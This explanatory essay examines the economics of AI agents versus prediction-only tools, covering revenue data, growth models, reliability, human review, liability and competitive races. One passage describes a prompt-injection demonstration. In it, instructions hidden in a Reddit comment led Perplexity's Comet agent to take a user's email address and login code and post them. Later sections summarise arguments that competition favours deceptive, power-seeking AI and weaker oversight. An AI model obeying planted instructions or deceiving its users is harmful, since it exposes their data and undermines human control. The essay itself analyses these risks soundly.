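Cowork is the obvious test. It was adopted faster than Claude Code was at the same age, according to the prospectus passage Rijo quotes. But unlike Claude Code, Cowork launched when millions of people were already familiar with agents, or at least with chatbots. Adoption also doesn't measure how much users pay. The $75 average suggests that, by the summer of 2026, the number of users had grown much faster than spending per user.

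Cognition, an independent coding company, shows the same early growth on a smaller scale. It said in September 2025 that annual recurring revenue from its programming agent, Devin, had risen from $1 million to $73 million in the nine months to June of that year. This is good evidence that firms will pay for programming agents, since Cognition had no chat business to rely on. But the figure is well over a year old and measures sales, not profit.

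### The size of the chat business

OpenAI, by contrast, built its business on a chatbot for the general public. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion the year before. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an annualised figure scales up recent sales to a full year, and OpenAI's total also includes its programming agent and the models it rents to other companies. Even so, OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot, was well ahead at that point.

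The audience for chat has kept growing. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gained 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Gemini's weekly figure must be lower, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once. Both apps can now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and neither total measures how many people use them only for questions.

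EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30% of American internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8% will use Gemini and 5.4% will use Claude. By that forecast, Anthropic earned $17 billion in a quarter with less than a fifth of ChatGPT's American audience. Even a chat company with a huge number of users could struggle to match that. If one in twenty of OpenAI's weekly users paid $20 a month, OpenAI would earn $14.4 billion a year from them, less than Anthropic earned in that quarter. Revenue from advertising and business customers would be additional.

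The higher earnings in this comparison come at least as much from selling to businesses instead of consumers as from selling agents instead of tools. A company can charge an employer more than it can charge a student, whatever the product does.

Consumer agents would provide a cleaner test, but they are new. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's agent, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast for a new product, but still less than 1% of ChatGPT's worldwide weekly audience. Muse is also free, and people can open an account without ever giving it a task. So far, most of the evidence that buyers will pay a lot for an agent comes from employers.

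How far agent sales can grow also depends on the supply of chips. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting every AI chip sold to date. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and Epoch expects the pace to slow. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. For revenue to grow so much faster than capacity, Anthropic must have taken a larger share of the world's chips, used them more fully or earned more from each, and all of those have limits.

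More capacity doesn't guarantee more revenue, either. If sellers had 4.6 times as much to offer and the price per unit fell to a third, revenue would rise by only about half. Buyers would get most of the benefit because they would pay less for the work. We need to look at a whole economy to estimate how large that benefit could be.

### Two worlds in one model

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can do any job at least as well as a person, and owners can make as many copies as their computers will run. Sytsma presents them as extremes that mark out a range, and not as forecasts. (Jaan Tallinn, who argued about tools with Karnofsky in 2011, is among the donors who funded the work. RAND states that donors have no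 influence on findings.)

Both worlds use a standard formula for output, Y, which depends on physical capital such as machines and buildings, K, the level of technology, A, and the number of human workers, L:

```
Tool World:    Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1-α)
Agent World:   Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × L_AI))^(1-α)
```

Here α is 0.35, L_AI is the number of AI workers, and ω is the number of people whose work each one does, anywhere from 1 to 10. In Tool World L_AI is zero, so the formula contains only human workers. If Agent World has 100 people and 100 AI workers that each do the work of two people, it has the labour of 300 people. With the same capital and technology, its output is 3^0.65 times that of Tool World, or about double.

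Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Sytsma measures research effort, R, as the equivalent number of human researchers:

```
Tool World:    R = (1 + ψ) × human researchers
Agent World:   R = human researchers + ψ_agent × AI researchers
```

The value of ψ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If it is 0.5, then 1,000 researchers with AI tools produce as many ideas as 1,500 without them. Tools can therefore never do more than nearly double the research effort, and any further growth has to come from training more people. Agent World has no such limit, because the number of AI workers rises with the stock of computing hardware, K_C:

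```
L_AI = χ × K_C
```

χ is the number of AI workers that one unit of hardware can run. The economy invests part of its output in hardware, the hardware runs more AI workers, and they produce more output to invest. Hardware also gets 15% cheaper every year. From some point between 2026 and 2030, χ itself rises as the price falls, which stands for AI systems that help to build or improve more of themselves.

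Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers:

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

In this model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year without AI. After 20 years, AI tools make it 3% larger than it would otherwise be, while agents make it more than three times as large on average.

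### A few explosive runs

The average of 3.55 is a poor description of a typical run. Compounding the growth rates over 20 years gives much smaller gaps:

```
median rates:  (1.046 / 1.020)^20 = 1.65
mean rates:    (1.058 / 1.020)^20 = 2.08
```

With the median rates, Agent World ends up about 65% larger than Tool World. This would still be an enormous gain, but it is far below the 255% average. The average is so much higher because Sytsma calculates it after the growth has compounded, so the few runs with explosive growth count for far more than the rest. In some of these, Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. A single run in which it ends up 1,000 times larger would alone add 1.0 to the average size ratio across all 1,000 runs.

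The median is the better estimate of what a government would probably give up by restricting AI to tools. A government that cares about even a small chance of extraordinary wealth might prefer the average, but the average depends more on the runs in which the model's assumptions matter most.

Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the runs, typically by 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma explains that this happens when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. This seems to conflict with the logic of Gwern's superset proof, which implies that an economy free to use agents can't do worse, because it can also choose to use only tools.

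The equations suggest that Agent World falls behind in these runs because the multiplier (1 + ψ) appears only in Tool World's research formula. Human researchers in Agent World therefore seem to lose the help of their tools. If 1,000 researchers with tools do the work of 1,500, Tool World stays ahead of an Agent World with the same 1,000 people plus 200 AI researchers of human ability, which does the work of only 1,200. So these runs don't identify conditions in which a real economy would benefit from a ban on agents.

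### How much follows from the assumptions

In Sytsma's model, slow growth in the number of people limits Tool World by design, and Agent World removes that limit. Sytsma acknowledges that this is the main reason agents earn more, and expected that result. The model adds an estimate of how much more they earn.

That estimate depends heavily on χ, which Sytsma found to be the most important factor in the difference between the two worlds. Sytsma classes χ as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. It ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01, so the most efficient agents in the model need a thousandth of the hardware that the least efficient ones do. The share of output that goes into computing hardware also matters a great deal. It ranges from 0.3%, roughly the 2025 level, to 10%.

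The model is especially unfavourable to Tool World because it assumes that tools only help researchers find ideas. An accountant who finishes twice as many tax returns with a chatbot, or a doctor who diagnoses more patients correctly, adds nothing to output in the model. If tools made every worker 50% more productive, Tool World's output would rise by about 30% even with no extra capital, since 1.5^0.65 is 1.30. That is ten times the 3% gain from tools by 2045 in the model. Including this effect would narrow the gap between tools and agents, but agents would still have the advantage of being labour that owners can copy.

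The assumptions behind Agent World are generous. Its AI workers can replace people in any job, each is at least as productive as an average person, and firms adopt them without disruption or political resistance. Anthropic's accounts describe a much less even market, in which some programmers spend very heavily and most office workers spend little. The agents on sale in late 2026 fit neither of Sytsma's worlds, since they do some jobs alone and need people for others.

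In the model, growth improves only marginally when AI agents make up between 10% and 50% of researchers, and the large gains come once their share passes 90%. If that is right, a country that kept people in charge of most research would lose little at first compared with a neighbour that had replaced half of its researchers. The loss would become serious only if the neighbour replaced nearly all of them.

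The most important assumption is that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In Agent World, billions of AI workers may outnumber human workers, and all of them work for human benefit. Sytsma doesn't claim that this will happen, but assumes it to find the upper limit of what agents could be worth. Karnofsky's case for tools in 2012 rested on the fear that alignment would not be solved, so the model can't settle that dispute and can only estimate how much it would cost to build tools instead of agents.

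Sytsma estimates that forgoing Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on one's attitude to risk. Someone who sees a serious chance of a catastrophe that ends the economy would find that price low. But Sytsma also estimates, with wide uncertainty, that bringing Agent World forward by one year is worth about 60% of GDP. A government or company that expects even a small part of that sum has a strong reason to hurry.

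## Where do predictions and human approval remain the better product?

Sytsma's two worlds leave a wide gap between AI that only assists people and AI workers that can do any job. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had described a possibility in that gap six years earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected people to meet their demand for AI by choosing and combining many narrow services, without needing a single agent that does everything. His model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is the most developed theory against Gwern's forecast.

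### Many services instead of one agent

In the world Drexler describes, the traveller would use one service to forecast traffic, another to compare routes and a third to book a seat. Each service has a bounded job and stops when the job is done. None has a standing goal, such as getting the traveller to every appointment on time, that it might pursue in unexpected ways.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* that the core idea of comprehensive AI services is to look at how people will develop general AI. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, starts from the fact that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". As developers automate those tasks, they get better at building new services, including services that build other services. The whole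 collection is general, even though no single service is, because it can produce something to meet each new need.

Drexler concluded that broad agents "offer no compelling value", because buyers pay for services and narrower systems can together supply the same ones. He also concluded that competition gives firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because speed matters most for tactical choices, such as a share trade or a turn of the steering wheel. A board that takes two months to decide whether to buy a rival loses almost nothing if AI draws up the options and the directors choose.

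Drexler's theory supports prediction-only products less than it may seem to. He counts agents as one class of service, so the booking service may act on its own if its job stays narrow. He and Gwern disagree about how broad an agent needs to be and who should set its direction, but hardly at all about whether software should act.

One objection is that somebody has to combine the services. A traveller who copies the traffic forecast into the route planner, and the route into a booking form, is doing work that buyers would rather avoid, by Gwern's first premise. If a program does the copying and decides what to run next, the program and its services together meet the definition of an agent. Another objection came from a reader who thought Drexler had overlooked people who want to get richer. They would greatly value an agent that can earn money with almost no supervision, even if services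 already covered the whole productive economy.

Drexler acknowledged that language models posed a problem for his account. He had imagined separate systems for specialised services, but one model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a single broad agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. In 2023 he granted that language models weakened this argument considerably, though not decisively. He still thought the world looked like one of AI services, since companies were adapting general models to particular tasks. But general agents now seemed easier to achieve than he had expected, and he wrote that "their development seems likely".

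His market argument therefore can't rest on the difficulty of building a broad agent. The best candidate for its basis is reliability, because errors have fewer chances to accumulate in a short, bounded job.

### A hundred steps at 99%

The multiplying errors that held back Auto-GPT get worse on longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, assuming a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.

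Self-repair improves those odds. A programming agent that misspells a file name, for example, gets an error message and tries again. If r is the share of its mistakes that an agent notices and repairs, its effective reliability per step becomes:

```
p_effective = p + (1 - p) × r
```

With p at 99%, even partial repair makes a large difference over 100 steps:

| Mistakes noticed and repaired | Effective reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps correctly |
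|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

The maximum r depends on the job at least as much as on the model. A failed test reveals a coding error immediately, but an email to the wrong client looks like an email to the right one, and the agent can't take it back even if it notices the mistake afterwards. An agent may also repeat its own error when it checks its work. If it misunderstood a clause in a contract the first time, it will quite likely misunderstand it again.

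Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose an agent still averages one mistake per 100 steps, but all of them fall in the hardest 10% of its jobs. The other 90% then succeed, compared with the 37% that the simple formula gives. A buyer who could tell in advance which jobs were hard would give those to a person and let the agent do the rest alone.

A person can raise reliability too, by stopping errors before later steps build on them. Suppose an agent can't repair its own errors, and a reviewer who catches every error checks its work after every ten steps and sends back any faulty stretch to be redone. If each stretch has no errors 90% of the time, 100 good steps take on average about 111 steps of work and 11 checks. If the reviewer checks only at the end and the agent starts over after any error, the job takes about 273 steps of work but fewer than three checks. Frequent checks save computing and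 waiting time but require more human attention. The break-even rule determines whether they are worthwhile.

### How long a leash do companies give?

In late 2025, most companies with agents in use let them work only for short stretches before a person stepped in. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in regular or trial use. Of those systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge. Many dealt with it by fixing the order of the work in advance and keeping the agent's part small, even though this limited what the model could do.

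Among developers at these firms who had compared an agent with other software or human labour for the same purpose, 83% preferred the agent. In the interviews, most of the teams serving outside customers used agents to support experts, who made the final check on the output. One team's agent prepared clinicians' requests for insurance approval, and another helped engineers sort through faults.

Speed also mattered less than it does for traders. Two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed could let them run in the background, sometimes overnight. The teams reported that an agent that needed several minutes was still ten times faster than people doing the same task. Amdahl's law still applies, so waiting for human approval limits the overall speedup, but this has little commercial importance when nobody is waiting for the result.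 If a batch finishes at three in the morning and somebody approves it at nine, the six-hour delay may do no harm.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. That includes any human assessment of quality, such as an expert grading a sample of outputs, so it doesn't mean that a person approved 74% of actions. The teams had few alternatives. Ready-made tests seldom fit a particular company's work, and three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks.

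The survey probably describes careful, fairly successful users. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and every question was optional, so some percentages rest on fewer than 70 answers. The answers also stop in November 2025, before Anthropic and others loosened their default approval settings. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as lasting estimates. The ten-step limit could well have grown since, but the reason for it seems more durable. Teams reduced the agents' autonomy until the results were reliable enough to use.

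Some of the findings fit Drexler's picture. In 59% of the deployed systems, the developers combined two or more models, for example by sending simple subtasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. But other developers kept an old model running only because a newer one broke their prompts, which has little to do with deliberately dividing the work between models.

### Finished jobs and saved hours

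A harder test is to give an agent a complete job and no supervisor. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compared the two results and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

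The best agent at the October 2025 launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Many of the failures were unfinished, poorly made or in files that wouldn't open. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the score describes only the market of late 2025. Even then, a freelancer might have saved many hours by using the same models for parts of a project and throwing away the bad parts. Human supervision was worth paying for at the time because the models were more useful with a person checking their work than on their own.

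METR has tried to measure directly how much time AI saves. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Customers' impressions are therefore poor evidence that a product saves time.

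METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, on more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Programmers | Change in working time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning participants | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new participants | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

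Both of the later ranges include no change at all, but METR thinks the true gain was larger than the figures. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial therefore tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have helped with recruitment.)

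Autonomy also made task times harder to measure. Some participants started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they could no longer say how long the first task had taken. The trial was therefore poorly suited to detecting the benefit of this parallel work, which is one of the main things an agent offers over a chatbot.

Later evidence points to larger gains but relies on weaker methods. In METR's May 2026 survey, tech workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, up from 1.3 a year earlier (summarised in Clawdbytes, 2026). The median estimate of the gain in speed was higher, at three times, partly because people used AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, where it saved many hours but added little value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code per day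 in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code is of similar quality, this would more than double a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

None of these studies compares an agent working alone with a person who uses AI. They show that supervised AI has become more useful, which helps companies sell products that leave a person in charge. But the most enthusiastic programmers now supervise several agents at once, and few seem to want to return to a tool that only makes suggestions.

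Google's own programmers work in a similar way, approving code written by AI. AI produced 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Yet in October Google DeepMind stated that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and noted that humans were still involved in the parts that AI was automating.

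The 88% doesn't measure how much the humans did. An engineer who writes one sentence of instructions and another who rewrites half of the file would both count. Still, AI was handling roughly one change in eight without either kind of help, at a company with strong reasons to avoid breaking its software. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a few weeks later, in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so a human may still steer most of the work.

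### Who answers for an action?

When an agent buys a kettle for a customer, the shop, the customer and the agent's maker may disagree about who made the purchase. A chatbot that only recommends the kettle avoids this dispute, because the customer buys it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon objected that the agent entered its site without permission and posed as an ordinary person's browser. Perplexity replied that the agent worked for the customer and should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary order in Amazon's favor, reasoning that a customer's permission is not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. A tool that compared items and left the purchase to the customer would have avoided the dispute over shopping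 in customers' accounts.

Suppose an adviser and an agent each handle 10,000 purchases a month and get one in a thousand wrong. Customers spot some of the adviser's ten bad suggestions before buying, but the agent's ten mistakes are already purchases, and somebody has to return the goods, recover the money or pay for the loss. Advice still carries legal risk, and families have sued chatbot makers over what their products told vulnerable users.

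Insurance could turn that uncertain loss into a fixed monthly cost, but insurers have become wary. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The clauses apply to all generative AI, so a company can't avoid them by selling a chatbot instead of an agent. Agents and chatbots do differ in how large a claim could become and how many could arrive at once. A firm that can't insure an action has to use the full loss as L in the break-even rule, which makes a human reviewer cheaper by comparison.

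Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI may read. The attack can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, demonstrated this with Comet in August 2025. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent went to the user's account page, found the email address, requested a login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted both the address and the code where the attacker could see them. A product that could only write summaries might have written a wrong one, but it couldn't have read the user's email.

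This kind of attack also makes calculations of compounding error less reliable. Ordinary mistakes happen by chance, and an agent makes fewer of them as it improves. An attacker looks for the one page in a million that fools the agent and then sends many people to it. A seller who measures a failure rate of one in 10,000 on normal pages therefore learns little about how often the agent will fail under attack. Requiring the user's approval before payments and messages gives some protection, if the user notices that the request makes no sense.

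### Weather, proteins and scans

Weather forecasting has adopted AI rapidly, but it still provides forecasts rather than agents, because an agent cannot control the weather for a customer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies national weather services, began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The AI model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics-based one.

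The forecast's users also want to do very different things with it. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. A concert organiser who would lose $10,000 in a downpour should pay $1,000 for a tent, since the expected loss is $3,000. A café owner who would lose $200 shouldn't spend $100 on moving the tables indoors, since the expected loss is $60. Both can use the same forecast, but each has to supply what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement. Officials still decide on evacuations because the stakes are high, but most other decisions stay with people because of the nature of the task, and regulation plays very little part.

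Agents can use the same forecasts. Google offers its AI forecasts to developers through its cloud services, and a delivery company's agent could fetch one and reroute the vans before anyone has checked the weather. The forecaster would still have a customer, but the dispatcher who used to read the forecast would no longer be involved in the decision.

AI for protein structure has remained a prediction product for a similar reason. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts its three-dimensional shape, with a confidence score for each part. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. No law requires a biologist to be involved between the prediction and the experiment, but the predicted structure is often exactly what a biologist wants, and the next step may be months of laboratory work that software can't do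 on its own.

But researchers have already built agents that use AlphaFold. In 2025 a team led from Stanford University had language-model agents design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents combined AlphaFold with two other specialised programs, with occasional guidance from a human researcher, and the team tested 92 of the resulting designs in the laboratory. Three of the 20 company teams in Pan and colleagues' study similarly paired chemistry models with a general reasoning model. This is close to what Drexler described, except that an agent now does much of the combining he expected people to do.

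Radiology is the case where letting AI act on its predictions would save the most in wages. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Nearly all the radiology devices help doctors read scans or decide which to read first. Some already take a small action themselves, such as alerting a specialist when they detect signs of a stroke on a brain scan.

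Regulation keeps the doctor in place, but regulators have allowed exceptions for narrow tasks. In 2018 the American agency authorised a system that screens diabetic patients for eye disease without a specialist's interpretation, and its maker agreed to take on liability for its errors. Since 2022 European rules have allowed ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, to report on clearly normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. High stakes also keep the doctor in place, because a missed tumour means a very large L in the break-even rule, and a hospital that removes the reviewer needs somebody else to accept the blame.

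In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women, prediction software reduced radiologists' work without replacing them. Two radiologists normally read every scan there. In the trial, the software scored each scan for risk, and at least one radiologist still read every scan, but most of the low-risk ones had only one reader. The number of readings fell by about 44%, and doctors found 29% more cancers than with the usual method.

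## Can one company hold back while its rivals do not?

A hospital that keeps its radiologists is partly protecting itself, because it would be held responsible for a missed tumour. A company that gives up profitable agents over the harm they might do to other people is in a harder position. It bears the whole loss of profit, while everyone shares the benefit of its caution and its rivals can take the customers it turns away.

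### Fourteen, ten, seven and four

Suppose two firms sell prediction-only products, and each has to decide whether to start selling agents. If both hold back, each earns 10, say in billions of dollars a year. If only one deploys agents, it earns 14, and the other loses customers and earns 4. If both deploy, they divide the same customers, spend more on computing and both suffer when accidents put buyers off, so each earns 7. The table shows what one firm earns:

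| The firm's choice | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 4 |
| Deploy agents | 14 | 7 |
| Deploy agents and pay a charge of 5 | 9 | 2 |

Without the charge, each firm earns more by deploying whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival deploys. Both firms therefore deploy and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require greed or carelessness, because both firms may sincerely prefer a market without agents.

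If any firm that deploys must pay a charge of 5, whether as a fine, a tax or damages, deploying earns 9 against a rival that holds back and 2 against one that deploys. Holding back is then better in both cases, and if both firms do so, neither pays the charge. But the charge has to be large enough. At 3.5, deploying would earn 10.5 against a rival that holds back and only 3.5 against one that deploys. Each firm would then do better by doing the opposite of the other, so one of them would deploy agents.

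Firms also compete year after year. Suppose each promises to hold back for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, because its rival then deploys too. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, those later losses are worth 27 today, which far exceeds the gain of 4. Secrecy weakens this deterrent, because a firm that could hide its agents from its rival for six years, while still earning 14 a year from them, would profit from breaking the promise. The deterrent disappears if the first firm to deploy wins the whole market, as Karnofsky expected in 2011, because the rival then has no way to respond.

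The game leaves out several things that matter in practice. A shared promise to hold back is more likely to be broken when more companies make it. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, two companies will both keep it 90% of the time, but ten will all keep it only 60% of the time. Even if a developer doesn't sell agents, customers can build them on a model they rent from it. A reputation for caution may also bring in business, which would raise the payoffs for holding back in the top row.

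The firms may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks agents are safe and expects both firms to earn 12 by selling them, it has no reason to want an agreement. The table also leaves out the harm to outsiders, so even two firms that are content with their profits may be doing something the public would want to stop.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a harsher contest, in which only the first team to build a powerful AI matters. Each of n teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also have a level of enmity, e. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers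 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

```
s = µ / (e × n)     (but never more than 1)
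```

Extra teams make everyone less careful, because a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose from its own recklessness. Knowledge usually makes things worse too. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

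A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can be careful only if it is well ahead. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Reducing e to 0.5 cuts the 60% chance of disaster in the top row to 20%.

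Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. When µ is 6 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak. The race can also be safer when teams know everyone's skill rather than only their own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

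A common defence of cautious companies is that they can get ahead first and slow down later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) attributes such a plan to Anthropic and expects the company's lead to be less than a month. In the model, a lead that short would improve safety very little.

The result about knowledge is compatible with the two-firm game because the race concerns what companies know about each other's skill, while promises in the game last longer if each company can see what the other is doing. An inspector can support such promises by reporting that a company has kept its safety rules, without revealing how good its latest model is.

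The model fits a race to superintelligence better than it fits the market for office agents. That market has room for many sellers, so a company that comes second still has customers, and most accidents there are small.

### Selection without a decision

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety argues that competition would favour autonomous systems even if no company compared payoffs. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI products meet all three, since companies sell different agents, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells best.

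Suppose agents that work without approval have 10% of a market and their sales grow by 50% a year, while sales of agents that wait for a person's approval grow by 20%. After ten years, the agents that don't wait have 51% of the market, even if no buyer switches and no seller changes its mind. The cautious firms may think they are doing well, because their sales have grown sixfold.

Hendrycks describes how this might look from inside a company. People check the AI's output carefully at first. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save time. Later they replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals and give the system access to bank accounts to pursue them. Hendrycks argues that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

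Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI substantial control. They point out that the law makes human reviewers more expensive, because employers must follow minimum wage and workplace safety rules and pay social security contributions for them, but have few comparable obligations for AI systems. In the break-even rule, these obligations raise c, the cost of a review, without improving the review.

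Hendrycks's argument leaves open the possibility that competition rewards caution, because markets select for whatever buyers prefer, and buyers sometimes prefer the safer product. In one of his own examples, Microsoft's Internet Explorer dominated the browser market but lost its users partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and insecure. The teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 limited their agents to short runs because longer ones were unreliable, so competition may well have favoured less autonomy at that point. It will favour more autonomy as agents improve, unless their mistakes become serious enough to matter to buyers.

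Hendrycks goes further and predicts that the most successful agents will be selfish, deceptive and hungry for power. His prediction about deception depends on buyers failing to notice it, because they want an agent that finishes the job but not one that lies to them. He also acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process.

### What AI companies have given up

Anthropic was one of the first companies to hold back an AI product. By its own account, it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and what was already available had narrowed.

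The delay may have postponed the rush to build chatbots by some months, but could not prevent it, because OpenAI could choose differently. ChatGPT became the famous product and still has several times as many American users as Claude. Yet by 2026 Anthropic was earning $17 billion a quarter. A firm that gets the 4 in the table one year doesn't have to get it every year, so a temporary delay is much easier to bear than a permanent refusal to sell agents.

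Promises about future models have fared worse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, originally committed the company never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued. OpenAI had already revised its own framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

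Kaplan's remark describes the right-hand column of the table, where a firm that holds back loses 3 and its rival deploys anyway. Whether holding back helps anyone in that case depends on how the companies' risks combine. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% when one of them stops. But that reduction disappears if the company's customers and researchers move to the other four and speed them up, and the total risk could even rise if the company that stopped was the most careful.

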